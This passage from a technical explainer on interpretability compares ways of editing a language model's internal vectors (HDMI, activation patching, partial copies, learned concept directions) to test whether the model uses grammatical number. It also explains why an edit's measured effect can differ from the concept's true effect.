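HDMI is a poor tool for finding out what a model uses, however well it scores. In the last layer, the model's score for a word is a linear function of the vector, so the gradient is the same at every step. The 30 steps of size 1 add up to

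$$h' = h + 30\,(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}),$$

where $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the weights that the model uses to score the two words. The edit changes the verb by design, so a changed verb is no evidence that the model uses the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues accordingly judge the edit only by validation probes. But in the last layer, a probe for number may partly be reading which verb the model is about to write.

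The study doesn't include an erasure method, so it is still unknown whether the gap Canby and colleagues found in BERT also appears in larger models.

### Copying from a real paired text

We can also copy the counterpart from a text that has the target value instead of computing it. For example, we run the model on "The boy with the keys" and on "The boys with the keys". At a chosen layer, we replace the first text's vector for "boy" with the second text's vector for "boys", then let the first run finish. Researchers call this activation patching, or an interchange intervention when they copy only the part of the vector that holds one concept.

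We can find out whether number changes the verb by comparing the outputs for the two texts, without copying anything. Copying shows where the model keeps the information. If a copy at "boy" changes the verb in layer 3 but not in layer 8, the model has probably passed the number on to other words by then. Copying at the verb's position in the last layer is useless, because it reproduces the second text's answer however the model reached it.

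A complete copied vector is realistic by construction, although the vectors around it still belong to the other text. It also carries every difference between the two texts. A copy from "The girls with the keys" would change gender as well as number. To limit this, one can copy only the part of the vector along the concept's directions. If $h$ is the original vector, $h^*$ the paired text's vector and $P$ the projection onto those directions,

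$$h' = h + P\,(h^* - h).$$

In the two-dimensional example, the original text is at (−1.5, 1). If a real counterfactual is at (0.5, 1.3), copying both coordinates gives (0.5, 1.3), and copying only the first gives (0.5, 1). The first coordinate comes from the real counterfactual, so we don't have to choose between a mean shift and a reflection.

However, partial copies can be unrealistic. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with vectors that fill a disc of radius $r$. If we take the first coordinate from a point at $(r, 0)$ and the second from a point at $(0, r)$, we get $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. In their experiments, partial copying was one of the three kinds of edit that produced unnatural vectors.

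The partial copies used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to copy by adjusting them until the frozen model gives the answer expected for the paired text. Like HDMI, it uses the expected answer to construct the edit, so only its accuracy on new pairs counts as evidence.

The main drawback of copying is that it needs pairs of texts. A program can make thousands of pairs for grammatical number, but a person may have to rewrite biographies or reviews by hand. AlterRep and the other swaps need only labelled texts. None of the scores above includes copying, so there is no direct comparison.

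*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers learn a concept's directions from a small number of pairs and then use them to edit texts that have no pair. They subtract the two vectors in each pair and look for a few directions that account for most of the differences. Sood also lists signs that no such directions exist. For example, splitting the set of pairs in half may give different directions for each half, or movement along the directions may correlate with text length as strongly as with the concept. In those cases, researchers should not claim to have isolated the concept.

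### The effect of the edit and the effect of the concept

All of these experiments measure what a particular edit does to a particular model. Sood describes the result as "local" and dependent on the representation, and distinguishes it from the effect that the concept has in the world. Even the narrower claim that the model uses the concept requires a further step. If the output responds roughly linearly to small changes, then

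$$\text{measured effect} \approx a\,E_{\text{concept}} + \sum_j b_j\,E_j,$$

where $E_{\text{concept}}$ is the effect of fully changing the concept, $a$ is the fraction of that change the edit achieves, and each $b_j$ is how far the edit also changes some other feature with effect $E_j$. The measured effect equals the concept's effect if $a = 1$ and every $b_j = 0$, which is to say if the edit is complete and selective.

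Suppose a model ignores the subject and makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. Fully changing that noun's grammatical number shifts the model's preference by 4 units. If an edit to the subject's number also makes 30% of the full change to the nearest noun's number, its measured effect is 1.2, even though the model doesn't use the subject. In a different model that does use the subject, where fully changing the subject's number has an effect of 4, an edit that makes a quarter of that change has a measured effect of only 1.

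The validation scores can reveal such problems, but we can't insert them into the formula to correct the result, because they are based on a probe's probabilities, which needn't change in proportion to whatever the model uses. They also cover only labelled concepts. Sentences in which the concept shouldn't matter, like those without relative clauses in the AlterRep study, help detect changes to unlabelled concepts, because an edit that changes the output there must be changing something else that the model uses.
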